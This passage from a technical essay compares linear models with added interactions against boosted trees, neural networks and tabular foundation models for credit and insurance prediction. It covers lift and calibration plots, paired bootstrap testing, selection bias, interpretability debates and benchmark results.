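All these models fit the main effects first, which can make them understate interactions between closely related inputs. Suppose the true formula is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the two inputs are almost equal. The product x₁x₂ is then close to x₁², so the first stage fits much of it as a curve in each input, and the second stage finds only a weak interaction. The predictions may be accurate, but an analyst who relies on the fitted interactions would underestimate this one.

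### How insurers build a pricing table from a boosted model

Insurers often need prices that they can file with a regulator as a table. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, designed a method called maidrr that turns any machine-learning model into a generalised linear model with grouped inputs:

1. Calculate the partial dependence curve for each input.
2. Group values where the curve is similar, with a penalty for using many groups. An input that ends up with only one group drops out.
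3. Use the H-statistic to select the stronger interactions, subtract the two separate curves from each pair's joint partial dependence, and group what remains.
4. Fit a generalised linear model to the real claims, using the groups as inputs.

The linear model uses the groups found by the boosted model, but its coefficients are estimated from the real claims. In a Norwegian motor insurance portfolio, the final model had four inputs and one interaction. The interaction lowered the expected number of claims by 8% for certain combinations of region and annual driving limit.

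Across six motor portfolios, the method's prediction error was 0.03% to 1.8% higher than the boosted model's, and 0.64% higher on average. For a plain linear imitation of the boosted model, the average was 4.79%. But the boosted model was fairly easy to match, because its trees had a depth of only 2 and so could only contain interactions between pairs of variables. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) later used the same approach to build pricing tables from neural networks.

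### Lift, gains and ROC curves

Suppose a lender has holdout data on 10,000 past applicants, of whom 500 defaulted. It ranks them from highest to lowest predicted risk under each of three models and counts the defaults among the riskiest 1,000:

| Model | Defaults in the riskiest tenth | Share of all defaults | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Linear model | 150 | 30% | 3.0 |
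| Linear model with three interactions | 175 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Boosted trees | 180 | 36% | 3.6 |

Lift is the default rate in the selected group divided by the overall default rate. For the linear model, that is 15% divided by 5%, or 3.0. A lift chart repeats the calculation for other groups, such as each successive tenth of the ranking. A gains curve plots the cumulative share of all defaults found as the lender moves down the ranking. The linear model's curve passes through 30% at the first tenth.

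A ROC curve is similar, but its horizontal axis is the share of non-defaulters that the lender would wrongly select. With the riskiest tenth as the cut-off, the linear model selects 30% of the defaulters and 850 of the 9,500 non-defaulters, or 8.9%. The boosted model selects 36% of the defaulters and 8.6% of the non-defaulters. The AUC, which is the area under the whole curve, summarises every possible cut-off, including many that the lender would never use, so two models with almost equal AUCs can still differ in the riskiest tenth.

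By this measure, the three interactions close 25 of the 30 defaults between the linear model and the benchmark, or 83% of the gap.

### Calibration and double-lift plots

Lift, gains and ROC curves depend only on the order of the predictions. If every predicted probability of default were halved, all three plots would stay the same, but a lender that based its interest rates on those predictions would charge too little. A calibration plot reveals this error by grouping applicants with similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual default rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 20% default.

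A double-lift plot compares two models where they disagree. The analyst divides one model's prediction by the other's for each applicant, sorts the applicants by this ratio, and splits them into groups. The plot shows both models' average predictions and the actual default rate in each group.

In the loan example, the additive model and the model with interactions predict different default rates for only two of the eight groups, which are at opposite ends of the plot. If the actual default rates in those groups are close to the predictions of the model with interactions, those interactions are probably real. An ordinary lift chart would show that one model ranks applicants better, but would not identify these two groups.

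### Whether a gap of five defaults is real

The boosted model found only five more defaults than the linear model with interactions, which is a small gap compared with the count's standard error of about 11. That standard error is √(500 × 0.36 × 0.64), assuming each of the 500 defaulters has a 36% chance of being in the riskiest tenth.

However, this calculation is too crude for comparing two models on the same applicants. If the holdout data happen to contain many defaulters who are easy to spot, both counts rise together, and the gap between them hardly changes. The uncertainty in the gap comes mainly from defaulters whom only one of the models places in its riskiest tenth. The table shows how much this matters:

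| Defaults found by both models | Only by the model with interactions | Only by boosting | Approximate standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 1 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 165 | 10 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 120 | 55 | 60 | 10.7 |

The gap is five in every row, but it ranges from about half a standard error to almost two. The same reasoning can show that a gain is clearer than it first appears. The linear model with interactions found 25 more defaults than the plain linear model. If the two counts were independent, the standard error would be about 15, and the gain could easily be chance. But if the two models have 140 defaults in common, the standard error is only 6.6, and the gain is almost four times the standard error.

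A paired bootstrap takes the overlap into account. The analyst draws 10,000 applicants at random from the holdout data, with repeats allowed, and keeps each applicant's outcome together with the predictions of all the models. The analyst then ranks this sample under each model, counts the defaults in the riskiest tenth, and records the gap between the models' counts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded gaps gives a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which model is better, though the true gap could still be large enough to matter. The same method works for differences in AUC or calibration error.

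### Choosing interactions on the holdout data

All of this assumes that the holdout data played no part in building the models. An analyst breaks that assumption by adding an interaction, checking the holdout lift chart, and keeping the interaction if the chart improves. Suppose none of the 190 possible pairs has any real effect, but adding one typically changes the count in the riskiest tenth by three defaults in either direction. If these changes are independent, the best of the 190 pairs will raise the count by about eight defaults through luck alone, more than the whole remaining gap to boosting. A bootstrap on the same data would not correct this, because it treats the chosen model as fixed in advance.

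The usual solution is to divide the data into three parts: one to fit the models, one to choose the interactions and settings, and one to make the final plots. Cross-validation can replace the second part by repeatedly splitting the training data. In either case, the analyst should use the final part only once. An analyst who changes the model after seeing the final plots needs new data for a fair test.

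Selection also affects the coefficients. If a developer chooses the strongest of 190 interactions and calculates its confidence interval from the same data, the interval will usually be too narrow and the estimated effect too large. Insurance regulators ask for these intervals when they review a linear model, so the developer should estimate them on data that did not influence the choice of interaction.

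### What the plots cannot show

Two models can have similar lift charts and still rank individuals differently. In the invented example, the riskiest tenth under boosting and the riskiest tenth under the linear model with interactions could in principle have no applicants in common, because the two groups contain 175 and 180 defaults, which together are fewer than the total of 500.

Henckaerts and colleagues give a milder example from Belgian motor insurance. Their pricing table reproduced 94% of the variance in the boosted model's predictions, and its prediction error was only 0.49% higher. But for an invented high-risk driver, the boosted model predicted 0.28 claims a year and the table predicted 0.39, which would raise the claims part of the premium by 36%. A double-lift plot might help find such cases, but it too shows only group averages. An insurer should also look at the distribution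 of differences between the two models' predictions, particularly near the cut-offs for important decisions.

A plot of one holdout sample also cannot show whether the benchmark's extra accuracy is stable. The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the choice of test cases, but it keeps the trained models fixed. The analyst has to retrain the models on different samples to find out how much of this gap depends on the training sample, and needs data from a later period to find out whether it lasts. If the gap disappears in later data, the lender gains nothing by adding interactions to close it.

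The US guidance on model risk allows benchmarking to support a review, but an assessment plot compares only performance. A model with three interactions and one with 300 could both have a lift of 3.5, so a reviewer who wants to know whether people can understand a model has to examine the model itself.

### Whether the linear model stays simple

Hall and colleagues write that this process preserves linearity and monotonicity if the analyst applies "caution, testing, and restraint". The condition matters because a single product term can remove both properties.

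Suppose U is card utilisation in per cent, H is the length of the credit history in years, and the log-odds of default include

0.03U − 0.002UH

The slope for utilisation is 0.03 − 0.002H, where H is the length of credit history in years. An increase in utilisation from 20% to 90% adds 1.4 to the log-odds for someone with a five-year history, adds nothing at 15 years, and subtracts 1.4 at 25 years. The coefficient 0.03 is the slope only for someone with no credit history.

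The reversal after 15 years may have no basis in the data. Perhaps high utilisation matters less as a history gets longer and eventually stops mattering. A simple product cannot level off like this, because it makes the slope change at a constant rate, so the slope has to cross zero somewhere. The analyst can check whether this happens within the range of real applicants. If the model contains only products of different inputs, the analyst only needs to calculate the slope at every combination of the lowest and highest values of the inputs that interact with utilisation, which takes eight calculations for three such inputs. If some slopes have the wrong sign, the analyst can constrain the coefficients, limit the range of H in the product, or use a GAMI model with a monotonicity constraint.

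A few such interactions are manageable. A lender whose model has three pairwise interactions can show each as a small table and still say exactly how a change would affect a given applicant. But the model no longer has the single effect per input that made the original easy to explain, and each further interaction involving the same input makes the explanation longer.

### Objections to calling linear models interpretable

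Some researchers think the original linear model was never as easy to understand as its supporters claim. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three meanings of transparency: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, understand each of its parts, or understand how the training algorithm behaves. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test, and a small neural network might do better. A linear model with heavily processed inputs fails the second, and Lipton notes that linear models often need such inputs to match the performance of neural networks, which can work with data closer to its original form. Adding interactions also improves a linear model's performance but makes its parts harder to understand.

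He also warns that coefficients depend on the model's other inputs. For example, vaccination could have a positive or negative coefficient in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. However, he accepts that linear models do better on his third test, because training provably reaches a unique solution. He adds that they seem to have a better record in studying the natural world.

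Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, dispute the 2017 article's praise for the "elegant simplicity" of linear models. They imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer if 0.3 × tumour size + 0.4 × a measure of its shape + 0.5 × its percentage growth is more than 10. They ask what such a sum could mean to a doctor, even if the rule were always right. Measuring size in square centimetres instead of square millimetres would change its coefficient from 0.3 to 30, making size look more important than growth. They accept linear models for inputs of the same kind, such as temperatures at different times, but otherwise prefer decision trees and logical rules. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) calls sums of unlike quantities "quasi-explanations" at best.

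The objection about units is right about rankings but not about effects, since an increase of 100 square millimetres adds 30 points to the score in either unit. Adding unlike quantities also makes sense once they are converted to a common scale. A shopping bill adds up apples and oranges by converting both into money, and the coefficients of a logistic regression convert utilisation and credit history into log-odds. A doctor may still reasonably want to know why a given increase in a tumour's size should add that many points.

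*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. A linear model's coefficients describe it completely and faithfully, but a non-expert may not find the description plausible. Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) notes that correlation often gives coefficients signs that experts reject. Such a coefficient still describes the model correctly, but it can be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the input in the real world. Machine-learning models trained on the same data have this problem too.

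Product terms weaken the case for explaining a model by its coefficients, because recoding one input can change the coefficients of others, as it did in the loan model. In the utilisation example, measuring credit history as years above or below the average of ten would lower the coefficient of utilisation from 0.03 to 0.01. The lender should therefore report the effect of utilisation at particular lengths of credit history, such as five and 15 years, instead of the coefficient alone.

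## How much accuracy the additional interactions bring

A lender that keeps a linear model with a few chosen interactions loses accuracy only if the omitted interactions would have improved its predictions. The difference in accuracy between a plain linear model and boosted trees doesn't show whether they would have, because boosted trees capture nonlinear effects of single inputs as well as interactions. A useful comparison also includes an intermediate model, such as one with nonlinear effects and pairwise interactions but no higher-order interactions.

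Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, give an example in which curvature explains the whole gap between a random forest and logistic regression, since there is only one input and so no interactions. The input ranges from −10 to 10, and the outcome is "yes", apart from some noise, only between −6 and −2.5 or between 0 and 1.5. The random forest classified 94.8% of cases correctly, and logistic regression 74.8%, about the same as always answering "no". When the log-odds rose in a straight line, logistic regression did better, with 90.7% correct against 74.6% for the forest.

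### Adding a forest's interactions to logistic regression

The same researchers compared the two methods on 556 public data sets with yes/no outcomes. Logistic regression without interactions had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for the forest. On the 277 data sets with 5 to 110 inputs and 50 to 2,500 cases, the averages were 0.78 and 0.86, and the mean difference before rounding was 0.077.

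They then tried to close this gap with a program called InteractionTransformer. It trains a forest, uses SHAP to score the pairwise interactions in each prediction, sums the scores over the training cases, and adds the strongest pairs to the logistic regression as product terms. It does not add curved terms or interactions among three or more inputs.

Adding the pairs brought modest gains. Levy and O'Malley fitted a least-squares line to the results, in which the improvement equals 0.26 times the forest's lead, minus 0.01. Such a line passes through the averages, so a mean lead of 0.077 implies a mean improvement of about 0.01, roughly an eighth of the gap. The logistic regression with added pairs still beat the forest on 61 of the 277 data sets. The researchers also report that the two performed about equally on 37 data sets, but they picked these afterwards because the added pairs had worked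 unusually well there.

The gain in accuracy from interactions varies widely between data sets, which an average does not show. In one example about interacting genes, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.47, worse than guessing. The forest reached 0.80, and logistic regression with pairwise interactions added reached 0.85. In a diabetes data set, the forest and the plain logistic regression both scored 0.83, and adding interactions made no difference.

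Levy and O'Malley acknowledge that data sets from a machine-learning repository may favour machine learning. They cite a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. One possible reason for the difference is that doctors often choose the inputs of clinical models because they already know those inputs matter.

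Allen and Tkatchenko (2022), in *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences*, argue that flexible models often perform no better than linear regression with suitable transformations and interactions. In one of their examples, even a linear model without interactions predicted the adult height of 6,283 people from childhood data with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a neural network. Their second example supports the argument less well. They call the two models' performance comparable for 2,431 short RNA sequences, but the network's R² on test data was 0.53 and the linear model's was at most 0.45. In a third example, predicting the energy of crystals from only the percentage of each chemical element, the network was clearly more accurate, and its advantage grew with the amount of data.

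### TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, provide a stronger test. They selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates, tried up to 200 settings for most models, and combined the best versions of each model in a weighted average. The results come in two units:

- **Elo**, a rating system from chess, counts how often one model beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.
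- **Improvability** is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own, averaged over the data sets. For yes/no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 and the best method has 0.83, the errors are 0.20 and 0.17, and the improvability is 15%.

| Model, tuned and combined | Interactions allowed | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 919 | 30.6% |
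| Random forest | Limited only by tree depth | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | Selected pairs | 1292 | 14.4% |
| XGBoost | Limited only by tree depth | 1446 | 9.1% |
| CatBoost | Limited only by tree depth | 1489 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Limited only by tree depth | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP, a neural network | Any | 1569 | 6.4% |

Measured by improvability, the EBM closes 73% of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM, using only single-feature curves and pairwise interactions. It also does slightly better than the random forest, which can represent interactions of much higher order. But the Elo ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on about 80% of data sets, usually by a moderate margin.

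Higher-order interactions may explain part of that lead, but the two programs also build and tune their trees differently. TabArena doesn't include a model that fits curves without interactions, so we can't tell from it how much of the EBM's own advantage comes from pairwise interactions. In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the linear model has 962 points, still below an untuned random forest at 1000.

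### Sixteen interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only models that people can read directly. It tested nine methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, using R² to measure performance, and seven methods on 79 data sets with yes/no outcomes, using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases.

For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and a linear model with added powers and products of the inputs, chosen by a lasso. Plain linear models were in the lowest group. The added terms helped, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from curves (the powers) and how much from interactions (the products). When the researchers gave the test data a different range of outcomes from the training data, the model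 with powers and products fell in the ranking, while the plain lasso held up better.

An earlier study found that another additive model, IGANN, could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to that study's restricted settings, which allowed the EBMs no interactions. This is indirect evidence that pairwise interactions improve the accuracy of EBMs.

For yes/no outcomes, EBMs performed only slightly better than the other methods. The simple naive Bayes method did badly, and the results for the rest overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Performance depended more on the data set than on the model. The comparison did not include boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so it cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy a lender loses by avoiding them.

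### Tabular foundation models

The strongest recent competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. The user supplies a complete training table along with the new cases, and the network predicts the outcomes of those cases without adjusting its weights. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) traces these models to TabPFN, which in 2022 worked only on small datasets, and describes TabPFN's second version, from early 2025, as the first serious contender.

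*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, TabArena's successor, with 142 data sets and 11 models. Tabular foundation models significantly outperformed the others on half of the data sets and matched the best of them on another 20%. They did worse than tuned trees and conventional neural networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, and when the test data came from groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals. Some of the researchers disclose that they developed the foundation models in the comparison. The benchmark includes no EBM, so it does not show how close a model limited to pairwise interactions would come.

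Kalelioğlu (2026) tested 13 models on 19 data sets with 435 to 48,800 rows in *Tabular Models Benchmark*. LimiX-2, a foundation model, led with an Elo of 1503, compared with 673 for LightGBM and 554 for logistic regression. XGBoost came last with 527. Its ranking below logistic regression is hard to reconcile with TabArena and suggests that the settings or the choice of data strongly affected the results. Even so, the foundation models' lead is too large and too widespread to dismiss. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for recent foundation models on another benchmark, TabBench V2.

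This lead is weak evidence that the tables contain many high-order interactions. Foundation models do best on small tables, where such interactions are hardest to learn. Their training on other tables probably helps them identify plausible patterns, including simple ones. They are also harder to explain than boosted trees, because each prediction can depend on every row of the training table.

### Credit and insurance

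Hu and colleagues compared four models on one million mortgage accounts with more than 50 inputs. The aim was to predict serious trouble, such as bankruptcy or payments at least 180 days late. XGBoost could use interactions of higher order, while the other three could use no more than ten pairs:

| Model | AUC | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.861 | 0.0452 |
| GAMI-Lin-T | 0.856 | 0.0455 |
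| EBM | 0.853 | 0.0459 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.850 | 0.0460 |

The averages come from ten random splits, and each model's AUC varied by about 0.003 between splits. XGBoost's lead over the best model with pairwise interactions was 0.005. That difference might matter to a large lender, but most borrowers would never notice it. The comparison did not include a plain logistic regression.

FinRegLab found a larger gap between XGBoost and logistic regression, but XGBoost also had far more inputs. Two earlier examples are closer to the mortgage result. An additive model matched a neural network on FICO's credit data, and Henckaerts and colleagues' pricing tables came close to boosted trees that were limited to interactions between pairs of inputs. In these examples, models could reach most of the attainable accuracy without interactions among three or more inputs. None of the examples shows that a linear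 model without curves could do the same.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

A model can learn a high-order interaction only if the interaction is strong enough and occurs often enough in the data. Allen and Tkatchenko give the example of four inputs with ten equally common values each. If the inputs are independent, a particular combination of values for two inputs appears in 1% of cases, and a particular combination for all four appears in 0.01%. A data set of 10,000 cases would contain about one example of each four-way combination.

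Simulations by Hu and colleagues show how this interacts with correlation. They generated data from a formula with six pairwise and two three-way interactions. The table gives the mean squared error after subtracting 0.25, the part due to random noise that no model could predict:

| Inputs | Cases | XGBoost | GAMI-Lin-T, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50,000 | 0.247 | 0.353 |
| Independent | 500,000 | 0.087 | 0.309 |
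| Correlated at 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.136 | 0.087 |

With independent inputs, more data helped XGBoost a lot but the simpler model very little, because the simpler model is limited to main effects and pairwise interactions, which cannot fully represent a three-way interaction. With correlated inputs, main effects and pairs could reproduce much of the three-way interactions. The simpler model was then more accurate than XGBoost, which surprised the researchers because the real relationship was too complex for it to represent fully. The formula was mostly smooth, which favours the simpler model's straight segments over XGBoost's steps.

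Letting a model fit interactions that aren't there can also make it less accurate. On 50,000 cases with independent inputs and a formula containing 45 pairwise interactions but no higher-order ones, XGBoost's error above the noise was 0.278, compared with 0.057 for GAMI-Lin-T.

The gap is not always small on small data sets, however. In Levy and O'Malley's comparison, the forest's lead was larger on the 277 smaller data sets than on the full collection. A few hundred cases can be enough to reveal a strong curve or pairwise interaction.

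Noise in the outcome hides differences between models. When Hu and colleagues replaced the numerical outcomes in their simulations with yes/no ones, the models' AUCs all became very similar. Liu and colleagues found that models recovered the true effects less accurately from yes/no outcomes, which contain less information than numerical ones. Credit data have the same limitation, because a lender sees only whether a borrower defaulted, not how close she came.

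Poor measurement of the inputs has a similar effect. In simulations where the true relationship included a curve and an interaction, Allen and Tkatchenko found that a flexible model's lead over a linear one shrank when they sorted a continuous input into bins, and also when more of its values were missing. If a form records only whether income is above or below 40,000, no model can recover the curve within each group.

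Well-chosen inputs can also reduce the gap, because they can build interactions into a linear model. Card utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so the effect of a given balance depends on the limit. A linear model that uses utilisation therefore contains an interaction between balance and limit, although its formula has no product term. In the crystal example, by contrast, the inputs were so crude that the network had to learn all the chemistry itself.

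Tuning can matter as much as the type of model. With default settings, LightGBM and the EBM were almost level in TabArena, at 1206 and 1202 points. Tuning and combining versions added 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. Default LightGBM still did better on improvability, where lower is better, at 13.3% compared with 16.0%. But a lender that uses boosted trees without careful tuning may get little of the advantage seen in benchmarks. Restricting a model can also reduce its accuracy, as monotonicity constraints noticeably did on one of Koklev's five credit data sets.

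### Why many different models fit equally well

Models with similar accuracy can contain quite different interactions. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

Models with different interactions can predict about equally well, partly because there are so many possible models. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and there are 1,125,180 ways to choose three of them. If only one choice in a thousand predicts about as well as the best, there are still more than 1,100 such models, each with a different set of interactions. Correlated inputs add to the number, because a model can often replace an input with one that is closely correlated with it, or an interaction with a curve, while losing almost no accuracy.

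Errors about small groups also have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose two loan models agree about everyone except applicants with all three flags, who make up 1% of applicants. One model predicts that 57% of this group will default, and the other correctly predicts 27%. The first model's Brier score is worse by only 0.0009, which is 1% of the squared difference between the two predictions. A test on 1,000 applicants would include about ten from this group. The first model would predict about six defaults among them and the second about three, but ten outcomes are too few to show reliably which model is right. Yet the choice of model could decide whether an applicant in the group gets a loan.

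In the mortgage study, which used real data, GAMI-Lin-T's four strongest interactions included credit score with the unemployment rate and credit score with an indicator called "mod_ind". The EBM's search found neither. Several of its top pairs instead involved late delinquency, which applied to only 0.2% of observations. Yet the two models' AUCs differed by only 0.003.

An interaction found in a single ensemble therefore describes that ensemble and is weak evidence about how borrowers behave. It is suitable for a notice to a refused applicant, because the lender has to explain the model it used. An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers can retrain the model on other samples, try other algorithms, and check the interaction against outcomes in new data.

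Two pairs ranked highly in all three mortgage models limited to pairwise interactions: credit score with loan-to-value ratio, and early delinquency with how far ahead the model was predicting. These pairs deserve more confidence than those that appeared in only one model. However, agreement between the EBM and GAMI-Net is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the FAST search to choose their pairs and an error in that search can affect both.

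If many models predict about equally well (the Rashomon effect), some of them may be simple enough to explain, and a lender can look for one before accepting a model with hundreds of interactions. The search may fail, as it would if a strong three-way interaction affected many cases in the data.

### Images and language

Nearly all this evidence comes from tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as income or blood pressure. Erickson and colleagues excluded data sets made from images or text, including at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters, because specialised models now handle those tasks.

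Linear models are much less accurate than deep networks on raw inputs such as pixels and words. A linear model on raw pixels gives each position in the image a fixed weight. If a cat moves a little to the left, its ear falls on pixels with different weights, although it is still the same cat. A single pixel also carries almost no information without its neighbours. In language, adding up separate word scores cannot capture the meaning of a phrase such as "not bad".

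Allen and Tkatchenko count image analysis and language models among the applications that need deep learning. They also note that one can view a neural network as finding useful features automatically and then combining them in a final linear layer. A linear model can therefore work well on images if a network has already turned the pixels into suitable features, but the linear model's coefficients do not explain the interactions inside that network.
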